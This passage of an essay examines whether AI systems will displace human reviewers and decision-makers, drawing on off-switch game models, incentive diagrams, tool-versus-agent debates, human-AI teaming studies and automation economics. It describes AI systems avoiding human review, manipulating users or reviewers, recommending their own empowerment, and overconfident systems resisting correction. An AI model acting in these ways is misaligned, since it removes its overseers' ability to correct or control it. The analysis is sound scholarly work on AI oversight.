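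Philosophers disagree about how much this reasoning shows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish a version strong enough to support the fear that AI would seek power and disempower humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the basic idea but concedes that it often predicts little, because in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by any relevant notion of power. The idea is more useful for prediction when agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Replacing people requires much less power than that. A system that stops requiring a person's signature to save time, for example, gains hardly any.

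### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

Whether a system has a reason to act on the people around it depends on how those people are connected to its score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to check this using a diagram of the system's decision, its score and the relevant facts about the world, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. The system may have an incentive to control any fact that lies on a chain of arrows from its decision to its score, and it has no such incentive for other facts.

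The main example is a system that recommends posts and scores a point for every click. In the diagram, one arrow runs straight from the posts to the clicks. A longer path runs from the posts to the user's opinions and then to the clicks, because what people click on depends partly on what they think. The system may therefore have an incentive to change users' opinions, for instance by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably. Designers can remove the longer path by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions adds nothing to the score.

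The same method works for a hypothetical claims system with a human reviewer. The system's plan affects how long the review takes, and the review affects the settlement time, so the system may have an incentive to shorten or avoid reviews. The insurer could exclude review time from the settlement time. But if only approved claims count as settled, the reviewer's verdict still affects the system's results, and the system may have an incentive to write summaries that make approval more likely.

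These diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is, and the analyst has to know the causal connections beforehand. Everitt and colleagues note that designers often know many of these connections because they chose the objective. The method also describes the best possible policy for a given objective, and a trained system may never find that policy.

### A planner that recommends itself

In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that tool AI, which only gives advice, may not avoid these problems. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the AI into an agent that pursues that goal. The plan might do this implicitly, by having people consult the AI often and always follow its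 advice.

One commenter objected that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent must already be an agent. Armstrong replied that it might only rank plans by quality, as a tool would, and that the top plan might be to use this piece of software as an agent. His reply seems right, but it makes the "want" in his title misleading, because a system can rank plans without wanting to carry them out. Another commenter pointed out that Google Maps just gives a route when asked for one. But its designers gave it very few kinds of plan to choose from, whereas Armstrong has in mind a planner general enough to consider its own use. Even with such a planner, people would have to accept the plan before it took effect.

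Language models already give people some biased advice on matters that involve AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to recommend investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in most of the lists, usually in first place. When the researchers changed only a job's title, from an ordinary one to a closely matched AI-related one, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10%. This supports Armstrong only indirectly, because recommending AI as a career is very different from recommending that an AI system take charge.

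Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested whether language models would delegate to a human expert or an algorithm. They showed eight models ten past predictions from each, with the outcomes. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and each model had to bet $100 on one of them. In mid-2024 most of the models favoured the algorithm, some even when it was clearly worse, although nearly all had rated human experts as more trustworthy when asked directly. Bo and colleagues repeated the test in January 2026 with newer models, which were much better at picking the stronger predictor and leaned only slightly towards the algorithm. Even an unbiased model would choose people less often as algorithms improved.

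### When an optimiser benefits from deferring

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine that tries to serve a person has a reason to let that person overrule it. In their model, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to the human. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's payoff is whatever the human gains or loses, which is zero if the robot doesn't take the action.

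If the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human's answer is never worse than the alternatives, because the human stops only harmful actions. If the action might be good or bad, waiting is strictly better. The answer is information the system gets without losing anything, and such information can't make an ideal decision-maker's expected result worse.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and any value to her between −40 and 60 is equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, with an average value of 30, and otherwise gets zero, so asking is worth 18. Now suppose Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is then worth 40 and asking is worth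 40.5, but if there is even a 2% chance that Rob mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, booking without asking is better.

A simpler case shows how a system's reason to defer depends on human accuracy. An action is worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and a human reviewer misjudges it with probability *e*. If the system acts alone, the expected value is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. If it defers, the reviewer approves a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so the expected value is 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10*e*(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 10*e*.

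Deferring therefore beats acting alone only if *e* is below 1 − *p*, the chance that the system's own choice to act is wrong. So the system benefits from deferring only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it does. If waiting also lowers the payoff by *c*, then *e* must be below 1 − *p* − *c*/10.

| Chance that the action is good (*p*) | Value of acting alone | Deferring wins if the person errs less than | The same, if waiting costs 1 |
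|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 40% of the time | 30% of the time |
| 0.8 | 6 | 20% of the time | 10% of the time |
| 0.95 | 9 | 5% of the time | Never |

At a 95% chance of success, even a perfect reviewer isn't worth the wait. Anyone who cared only about results and trusted these numbers, including a human manager, would remove the reviewer for the same reason.

The result depends on the stakes, however. If a bad action has a payoff of −100 instead of −10 and waiting has no penalty, then at *p* = 0.95 deferring is worthwhile until the person errs about 34% of the time. Reasons to consult people should therefore last longer for decisions that could go very badly than for routine ones.

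Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that human error weakens the case for a machine deferring to people. They say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model and reaches a similar conclusion, that if the human is imperfectly rational, the machine will keep its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

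Even a perfectly rational person may lose the final say if the machine knows things that they don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant that has obtained some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. New code crashes an old computer, but old code does little harm on a new one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the pair's best expected payoff is 1. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, their expected payoff rises to 1.75. An AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to ask. In some versions of the game, giving the human more information makes the AI defer less.

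### Other reasons to keep people involved

These models show that a system's reason to consult people for information fades as it becomes more accurate than they are. They don't show that accurate systems will stop consulting people, because there are other reasons to do so.

People may value taking part in a decision even when a machine would decide better. Suppose being consulted is worth 1 point to them in the worked case, and the objective includes that point. This would offset a loss of 1 point from waiting. If waiting loses nothing, a reviewer at *p* = 0.95 could err up to 15% of the time, instead of 5%, and still be worth consulting. Amodei's view that people should sometimes stay in charge even if they make worse decisions amounts to giving participation such a value.

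Designers can go further and put deference above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this for agents meant to let people correct them or shut them down (to be corrigible). It gives the agent several goals in a strict order, so no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. It proves that this works in a version of the off-switch game. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI repeatedly chooses between acting and asking, and its incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned rather than from uncertainty about what people want. Both results are theoretical and assume a system with the right rewards. Developers would still have to train a system that reliably has them.

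The calculation can also go wrong because *p* is the system's own estimate. Suppose a system puts *p* at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6, and its reviewer errs 20% of the time. By its own estimate, it should act alone, but acting alone is actually worth 2, compared with 4 for deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that overconfident systems will be hard to correct. But they also found that a robot made more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, especially when it has many options. Developers who sell systems on their usefulness therefore have a reason not to add extra doubt as a safeguard.

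The off-switch game assumes that the robot and the human have the same payoff. If developers give a system the wrong objective, it can know its own goal very accurately and have no reason to accept correction, even though correction is then most needed.

Developers train current language models to follow instructions and written principles, to give answers that people prefer, and to succeed at tasks, so these models are not pure optimisers of a single score. How they treat people is therefore partly an empirical question.

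### Whether trained models ask for help

Chat assistants have become more likely to ask what a user means. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored models on whether they ask clarifying questions. The average was 24%, and twelve of the older models scored below 10%, but the newest at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%.

Agents that carry out long tasks did much worse in a spring 2026 test when they had to ask for missing or unclear information. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five necessary pieces of information from each programming or database task, or made them unclear. The agents could get this information by asking a language model that played a colleague. Four leading models solved 75 to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had full information from the start, but 4 to 24% when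 they had to decide for themselves when to ask.

The worked case can't explain this failure, because asking would have raised the agents' scores. Trinh and colleagues think training is the cause. Standard tests supply complete instructions and reward a lucky guess as much as a checked answer, so nothing penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. Even when Claude Opus 4.6 noted in its reasoning that it was stuck, it sometimes submitted an answer anyway.

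The researchers then trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and practice on database problems also improved its questions on programming problems. The simulated colleague always had something the agent needed, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model would consult a person who had nothing to add but wanted a say.

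In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of different rewards on an agent. The agent was given vague requests to find the part of a program that needed changing, and the simulated users it dealt with had preferences about how it should interact with them. Training on task success alone raised its task score from 39 to 57, but its score for respecting those preferences fell from 69 to 57. When the reward also covered the quality of the interaction, its task score was almost as high, at 56, and its preference score rose to 89.

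An agent can neglect people's interests while still involving them. When Sun and colleagues removed the reward for sparing users effort, the agent asked more and more questions that were hard to answer or useless. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the danger that agents trained on task rewards can exploit users' feedback through extensive interaction. This fits the account of indifference, because an objective that places no value on people's involvement may also place none on their time. Such an agent will rely on people while they have useful knowledge and ignore them once they don't.

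Sun and colleagues also recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with the agents. Their specially trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other models. Participants rated it 3.75, almost as high as GPT-5's 3.79, even though it solved 71% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 85%. Some complained that it asked too many questions.

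## Whether AI assistants give way to autonomous agents

The Advantage premise holds that most work and most decisions are cheaper, faster or better with no person involved. People who doubt it usually expect AI to remain an assistant. Researchers were debating whether it could remain one well before anyone had built a system that might settle the question. Experiments now also provide a fair amount of evidence on what a person contributes when working with AI.

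### Karnofsky's case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tool AI in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent with goals and worked on making those goals friendly to people. His argument, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts from Google Maps. The program scores many routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. The driver can take that route, ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky argues that the program has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to maximise anything.

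Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely side effects and the next-best actions, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can write the second one either way. Karnofsky thought they could separate them in nearly all the software of the time, so he expected AGI to work as a tool by default.

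Karnofsky also answered three objections. The first was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and would become an agent as it did so. He replied that a tool could take part in such a process and stop after a set number of rounds. The second was that a tool has to gather data, which is already a way of acting. He replied that it could work from fixed data and report what other data would be useful, and that people could drop particular reviews once experience showed they weren't needed. The third was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the Institute's theories of friendliness, so the remedy was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents.

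That was a fair reply to the Institute, but it doesn't challenge the Advantage premise, since he accepts that people may well prefer agents. His two-step picture also suggests that switching from a tool to an agent is easy, because whoever owns a good tool only has to rewrite the second step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Institute, answered him in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* and classed tool AI as a kind of "planning Oracle", a system that answers questions about what to do.

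AI companies have since built agents on purpose. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to user demand and investor excitement. In January 2025 Altman expected the first agents to "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft built its 2025 developer conference around them. Such marketing is decent evidence of what companies think customers will pay for, though weak evidence that agents do better work than tools. Many of these products still allow Karnofsky's separation, since a programmer can usually have a coding agent propose each change and wait for approval, but programmers may not keep that setting on.

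### The reviewer as a bottleneck

The standard reply to Karnofsky is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, first published in 2016. Branwen argues that agents will beat tools economically and will also be more intelligent.

The economic argument starts from the claim that customers want results rather than advice. A driver, for example, wants to reach the destination, and directions are only a means to that. A human trader is too slow to use even a good tip on which share to buy for the next few microseconds, but software that can place the order itself can profit from it.

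People also slow automated systems down. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the gain from speeding up part of a process depends on how much time the other parts take. Branwen applies this to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of trading.

When a person has to review an AI's work, the review time limits how much faster the job can get. Suppose a task used to take a person ten hours, and an AI now does it *k* times as fast, after which a person spends one hour reviewing the result. The whole job takes 10/*k* + 1 hours, so it can never be done more than ten times as fast as before. More generally, if review takes a fraction *r* of the original time, the job gets faster by a factor of 1/(*r* + 1/*k*), which can never exceed 1/*r*.

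| Speed of the AI compared with a person | Speed-up with a one-hour review | Speed-up without review | Further gain from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 times | 10 times | 2 times |
| 100 times | 9.1 times | 100 times | 11 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 1,000 times | 101 times |

The reviewer works equally fast in every row, and only the time the firm could save by removing the reviewer changes. Branwen concludes that the case for removing the human gets much stronger as AI improves, and that it may justify using an AI that is worse than a person in many respects if the AI is far cheaper or faster.

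Human review limits how quickly a firm can finish each task, but the firm can still finish more tasks by hiring more reviewers, reviewing only a sample, or giving reviewers software that helps them check faster. An hour's wait that would ruin a trading firm hardly matters to someone applying for a building permit. But the firm still has to pay its reviewers, and once the AI's part costs almost nothing, their wages make up nearly the whole cost of each task, so the firm is under pressure to drop them even when speed doesn't matter.

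The founders of Mechanize make a similar argument about physical work in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). In their example, a person who cleans a room with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish has to be in the room. A humanoid robot that does the whole job removes that limit, so a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once with no workers. Barnett and colleagues think this applies to virtually every job. They expect AI to augment workers in the short run, because its capabilities are limited, and to replace them in the long run.

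The example is persuasive about scale but leaves out prices. A thousand robots cost far more than a thousand vacuum cleaners, and they save money only if owning and repairing one costs less than paying a cleaner. The example also relies on the Capability premise, because it assumes a robot that cleans as well as a person does. Cleaning is also a convenient choice because anyone can see whether a room is clean, so the owner can do without a supervisor as well as a cleaner. Checking an audit or a diagnosis, by contrast, may take nearly as much skill as producing it.

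### Do agents also think better?

Branwen considers the second argument more important. Any hard problem involves choices about how to work on it, such as which data to look at, how long to keep calculating and what experiment to run next. A system that learns to make these choices well gets better answers from the same resources.

Some of the choices happen inside a single calculation. Attention mechanisms let a neural network concentrate on the parts of an image or sentence that matter most, and other methods let it run more steps on harder problems. Other choices concern training data. A network trained on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat may answer "dog" every time, but if it can request examples, it can ask for more cats. Still others involve the outside world. Researchers who analyse a trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the cases that a fixed plan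 would need. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of the board game Go, which made it about as good as a professional. It then surpassed every human player by playing against itself.

Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, in which case it is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also ranks systems by performance alone, while a buyer would consider the damage an agent might do. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but thinks the pressure to use them will remain.

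Many of the systems in these examples don't replace anyone. A network that chooses which part of an X-ray to examine most closely can still leave the diagnosis to a radiologist, and Karnofsky could have accepted such a network as part of a tool. The cases that count against him are those in which a system has to act on the world to learn. His answer was that a tool could list the data it needed and explain why. But if learning takes 300 rounds of experiments and each round waits a day for approval, the waiting alone takes most of a year. An agent with permission to run the experiments avoids that delay. The argument about intelligence, as it applies to people's jobs and decisions, therefore depends considerably on the argument about speed.

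### Capability without agency

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that capability and agency can be separated more easily than this. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) he compares language models with forklifts. Someone driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, but the forklift has no plans of its own. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict how a text continues. Barak said this stage accounted for 99.9% of the computation behind a system like GPT-3.5, and he described the later training that made it a chatbot as a light adapter. On this view, most of an agent's intelligence comes from a predictor that isn't an agent and that people or other agents could also use.

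The 99.9% figure is out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a "massive shift" towards reinforcement learning after pretraining. Cursor, which makes programming software, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it used more computation to train the model after pretraining than during it. Still, the share of computation is a poor guide to where ability comes from. Branwen, who opposes the tool view, calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". An agent may still get most of its knowledge from pretraining, which only trains it to predict text.

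Barak's argument is mainly about how power might be distributed, since many competing agents could draw on the same predictor. He doesn't claim that tools would be as profitable as agents, and he explicitly says he isn't arguing for always keeping humans in the loop. His argument offers workers little reassurance, because a tool can displace them without having plans of its own, as the forklift did.

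K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, offers a fuller alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a document would be one service and designing a circuit another. Together, such services could do everything people expect of AGI, including developing new services, without any one system pursuing open-ended goals. In his picture of automated engineering, one component discusses the design with the client, another turns the client's wishes into specifications, and others generate designs and test them. He thinks engineers already build complex systems this way, so a single all-purpose agent would add little.

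Drexler also argues that people can oversee AI research without becoming a bottleneck. He distinguishes participation, in which people do some of the work inside a process and may delay it, from guidance and monitoring. People who guide a process set its objectives and assess its results, while people who monitor it watch for danger and can intervene. Neither role has to slow the process down, because neither has to happen inside its fast part. Drexler makes this argument about basic AI research, not about applications that affect the world directly, many of which he expects to need extensive human involvement. Even within research, people who only guide and monitor no longer approve individual steps.

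Drexler thinks whether AI takes over decisions depends on how quickly they must be made. Competition favours giving AI direct control when speed is critical, as in guiding a missile or trading shares, but strategic plans that run for months or years leave time to think. If an AI system can make an excellent decision, it can also suggest several excellent options, and a leader short of time can scan them and choose by instinct. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone removes them by force.

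An AI that draws up the options for a decision has a lot of influence over it. Drexler proposes judging advice by the results it would have if the client followed it. An adviser trained that way gains nothing by making the client more likely to accept, whereas one trained to bring about a result gains by manipulating the client. This partly answers Armstrong's worry about planners that recommend putting themselves in charge, though that might still be the best plan. Drexler also concedes that advisers have to compete for clients, who may choose the most appealing advice over the best.

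Drexler describes the automation of human tasks as gradual but "potentially thorough", so people could still lose their jobs. His account therefore supports the Advantage premise for most labour but rejects it for high-level decisions.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose keeping the most capable AI systems from acting at all. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. It would help human researchers, and it could also serve as a guardrail that assesses an agent's actions before the agent takes them. They appeal to precaution rather than profit, and hope that developers and governments will choose the safer path. Because the guardrail would work at machine speed, it would remove the bottleneck of human review, but it would do so by replacing the human reviewer.

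### How reliable a replacement has to be

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI has to be almost flawless to automate a task, but not to assist a person with it. If they are right, AI could be faster than people at many tasks and still not replace them. One of their examples is an AI-run vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish.

An employer deciding whether to automate compares the machine with the person doing the job now, who also makes mistakes and costs more. In an invented example, an employee handles an insurance claim for $20 and gets 3% of claims wrong, while software handles it for $1 and gets 6% wrong. If each mistake costs the insurer $200, a claim costs $26 on average with the employee and $13 with the software, so the insurer saves money by switching even though the software makes twice as many mistakes. If each mistake costs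 $2,000, the averages are $80 and $121, and keeping the employee is cheaper. The averages are equal when a mistake costs about $633.

The demand for near-perfection therefore suits surgery and aircraft maintenance much better than routine paperwork. Whether the demand applies also depends on who pays for the mistakes. The people whom Michigan's MiDAS system falsely accused bore much of the cost themselves, and an agency that ignores such costs will automate too early.

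The other half of the claim, that an assistant can afford to be wrong, holds only if the user notices when it is.

### What people add to the machine

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working as teams. In the late 1990s some grandmasters began to play "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer. By Branwen's account, they at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Then players who weren't grandmasters did well by letting several programs suggest moves and choosing among them. By around 2007, roughly a decade after advanced chess began, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People on these teams now mostly prepare openings in advance.

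Chess favours machines about as much as a task can, since the rules never change and the computer has access to everything the human player can see on the board. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatoq and Malone (2024) covered a much wider range of tasks, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment provided results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination clearly beat people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores usually vary), but on average it did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

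| Results included | Combination compared with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 |
| Tasks that involve making a decision | −0.27 |
| Tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 |
| People better than AI when each works alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people when each works alone | −0.54 |

The estimate for creative tasks such as writing is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and only about a tenth of the results concerned such tasks. The bottom two rows, which bear most directly on the Advantage premise, show that working together helped when people were the stronger partner and hurt when the AI was. The off-switch models are theoretical but have a similar result, in which a system gains from deferring to someone only if that person makes fewer mistakes than it does. If this pattern holds, working together will hurt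 on more and more tasks as AI improves.

That result may not hold everywhere, because nearly all of these experiments used AI older than today's language models, and many had a person and a machine work on every case together, which is only one way to organise a team. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested what goes wrong in that arrangement in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's predictions and sometimes with the patient's medical history. The software was given only the image. Seeing the history improved the radiologists' assessments, but seeing the predictions didn't on average, even though the software was more accurate than about two-thirds of the radiologists.

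The radiologists gave the software's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated it as independent evidence, even though both had looked at the same picture. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists could unlearn these habits, the best arrangement would be to give each case either to a radiologist or to the software, and rarely to both. This is very different from the assistant that Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind, because people would keep some of the cases and lose the rest entirely. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring and the Wharton professor Gérard Cachon present the same doubts to a business audience.

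Trials published since then have had more mixed results. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 physicians written cases and asked how they would manage each patient. Those with access to GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources only, but took about two minutes longer per case. They did no better than GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign that the physicians improved on the AI's answers.

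Members of the public did much worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them to work out what might be wrong. Language models given the full descriptions identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models identified one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. The difficulty lay in the conversation, because users left out important details and didn't always pick up the right answer when a model gave it. An agent that could examine the patient itself would avoid some of these problems, which is close to Branwen's argument.

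The best result for teamwork between people and AI comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. In a trial of more than 100,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) compared this with a system in which AI scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest scores. The AI-supported group had slightly fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76), and an earlier report from the trial found that radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The trial shows that people can keep making the decisions while AI removes nearly half of the reading work. It can't show whether the remaining radiologist was necessary, because it didn't include a group that AI screened alone.

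*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports some of the largest published gaps between AI and doctors. Microsoft's diagnostic system got 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The doctors and the system worked separately, so the study didn't measure how well a doctor using the system would do. The results pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that such a pair would score somewhere between the two. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians using AI did about as well as the AI alone, but physicians without it were already much closer to its score. Microsoft's cases were also simulated, and in practice a generalist would normally refer the hard ones to a specialist.

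### Paying for careful checks

Most of these experiments measured people who were trying to do the task, but a reviewer in an ordinary job may stop trying if the machine is nearly always right. In 2025, Cachon and Hamsa Bastani, also a professor at Wharton, worked out what it would take to keep reviewers trying. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their finding that motivating people to oversee an AI becomes harder and costlier as the AI becomes more reliable. Cachon and Bastani call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

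In a simplified version, checking an AI's answer takes a reviewer $1 worth of effort and always reveals a mistake. The employer can see whether the final answer is right but not whether the reviewer checked it, so it pays a bonus for each right answer. A reviewer who approves everything without checking still collects the bonus unless the AI was wrong. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $10 to make the effort worthwhile. The employer pays the bonus on every case, and the minimum rises to $100 at an error rate of 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%.

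The employer may well decide that the check isn't worth it. With an error rate of 1%, a check that cost only $1 would pay for itself whenever a mistake cost more than $100. An employer who has to offer a $100 bonus needs mistakes to cost more than $10,000. In between, checking would be worth the effort, but nobody will pay for it. The employee who approves refrigerator claims at Allianz could be in this position if Project Nemo's agents rarely make mistakes. (The calculation assumes that the employer can't fine reviewers for wrong answers, which would be a cheaper threat.)

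Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if reviewers' pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping them careful rises without limit as the AI's error rate, *p*, approaches zero. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the cost grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes might do better, but for workers who don't mind risk, the minimum cost still grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the first minimum rises a hundredfold and the second only doubles.

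Random spot checks don't help either, because the AI is nearly always right on those cases too. Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant mistakes instead. Suppose the employer secretly puts a wrong answer into 5% of cases and pays $20 for each one the reviewer corrects. A careful reviewer then earns $1 per case on average, just enough to cover the effort, however accurate the AI is. This works only if reviewers can't recognise the planted cases, so the researchers suggest making small changes to the AI's answers or reusing mistakes people caught in the past.

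That seems a practical answer to the paradox as Bastani and Cachon posed it. It makes careful checking affordable, but not more useful. If the AI is wrong once in 10,000 cases, a mistake costs $1,000 and a check costs $1, then even a perfect check saves only ten cents on average. An employer who only counts money will stop checking, and will probably be right to. Employers will keep reviewers where a single mistake can be disastrous or where the law requires them.

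### What was left for one engineer

In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, described a case in which an AI was already doing most of the work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* recounts how Claude translated Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

That comes to nearly 49,000 lines a day, or 34 lines a minute around the clock, so the engineer can't have read everything. In Drexler's terms, their part must have been mostly guidance and monitoring. People also made the largest decision in the project, which was to move Bun to Rust.

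Porting a program suits an agent unusually well because the old program shows how the new one should behave. Software can run both and compare the results, so machines do much of the reviewing as well as the writing. This comparison can't establish whether a new product is worth building or whether users will like it. But the translation would have been far slower with an assistant that waited for a person to approve every change. Even at ten seconds per line, one engineer working around the clock would have needed about two months to approve half a million lines.

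## How competing firms can automate more than they would choose together

An employer that replaces a worker with AI saves a wage, but the worker then has less to spend, and other businesses bear most of that loss. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which this lost spending leads competing firms to automate more than they would if they decided together. Each firm can foresee this result but has no reason to automate less. The model is the clearest formal version of the Competition premise, but its central result depends on AI not being too cheap.

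### What one firm takes into account

Falk and Tsoukalas model a sector with *N* identical firms. Each firm pays a worker a wage *w* per task. AI can do a task at a cost of *c*, so automating it saves *s* = *w* − *c*. The first tasks are easy to automate, but each further one is harder to fit into the firm's work. They represent this with a friction *k*, so that once a firm has automated a share *α* of its tasks, the next one costs *kα* to integrate.

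The displaced worker loses *w* but recovers a share *η* of it through a new job, benefits or other income. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on the sector's own products. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

The firms sell the same product and divide the sector's revenue equally, so the firm that automated the task bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the loss and its rivals bear the rest. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on others and that the person making the choice therefore doesn't take into account.

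A firm keeps automating until the saving on the next task only just covers what that task costs it, which happens when *s* = *ℓ*/*N* + *kα*. It therefore automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The difference between the two is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, where 1 − 1/*N* is the part of the loss that each firm leaves to its rivals. (These formulas apply when both shares lie between zero and one.)

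Suppose there are five firms, the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 per task and *k* is 1. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost wages, and workers spend half their income in the sector. Automating a task then saves a firm 0.70 but reduces the sector's sales by 0.35, of which the firm itself loses 0.07. Each firm automates 63% of its tasks, because at that point the next task costs 0.63 to integrate and 0.07 in lost sales, which equals the 0.70 it saves. If the firms decided together, they would stop at 35%, because they would count the full 0.35 in lost sales.

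Compared with no automation, stopping at 35% would have raised profit by about 0.061 of a wage per task, averaged over all the firm's tasks. At 63% the gain is only 0.022. Workers lose more. Their income per task, including what they recover after losing their jobs, is 0.76 of a wage at the lower rate and 0.56 at the higher one. The same calculation for other numbers of firms shows how the excess grows with competition:

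| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Gain in profit per task | Workers' income per task |
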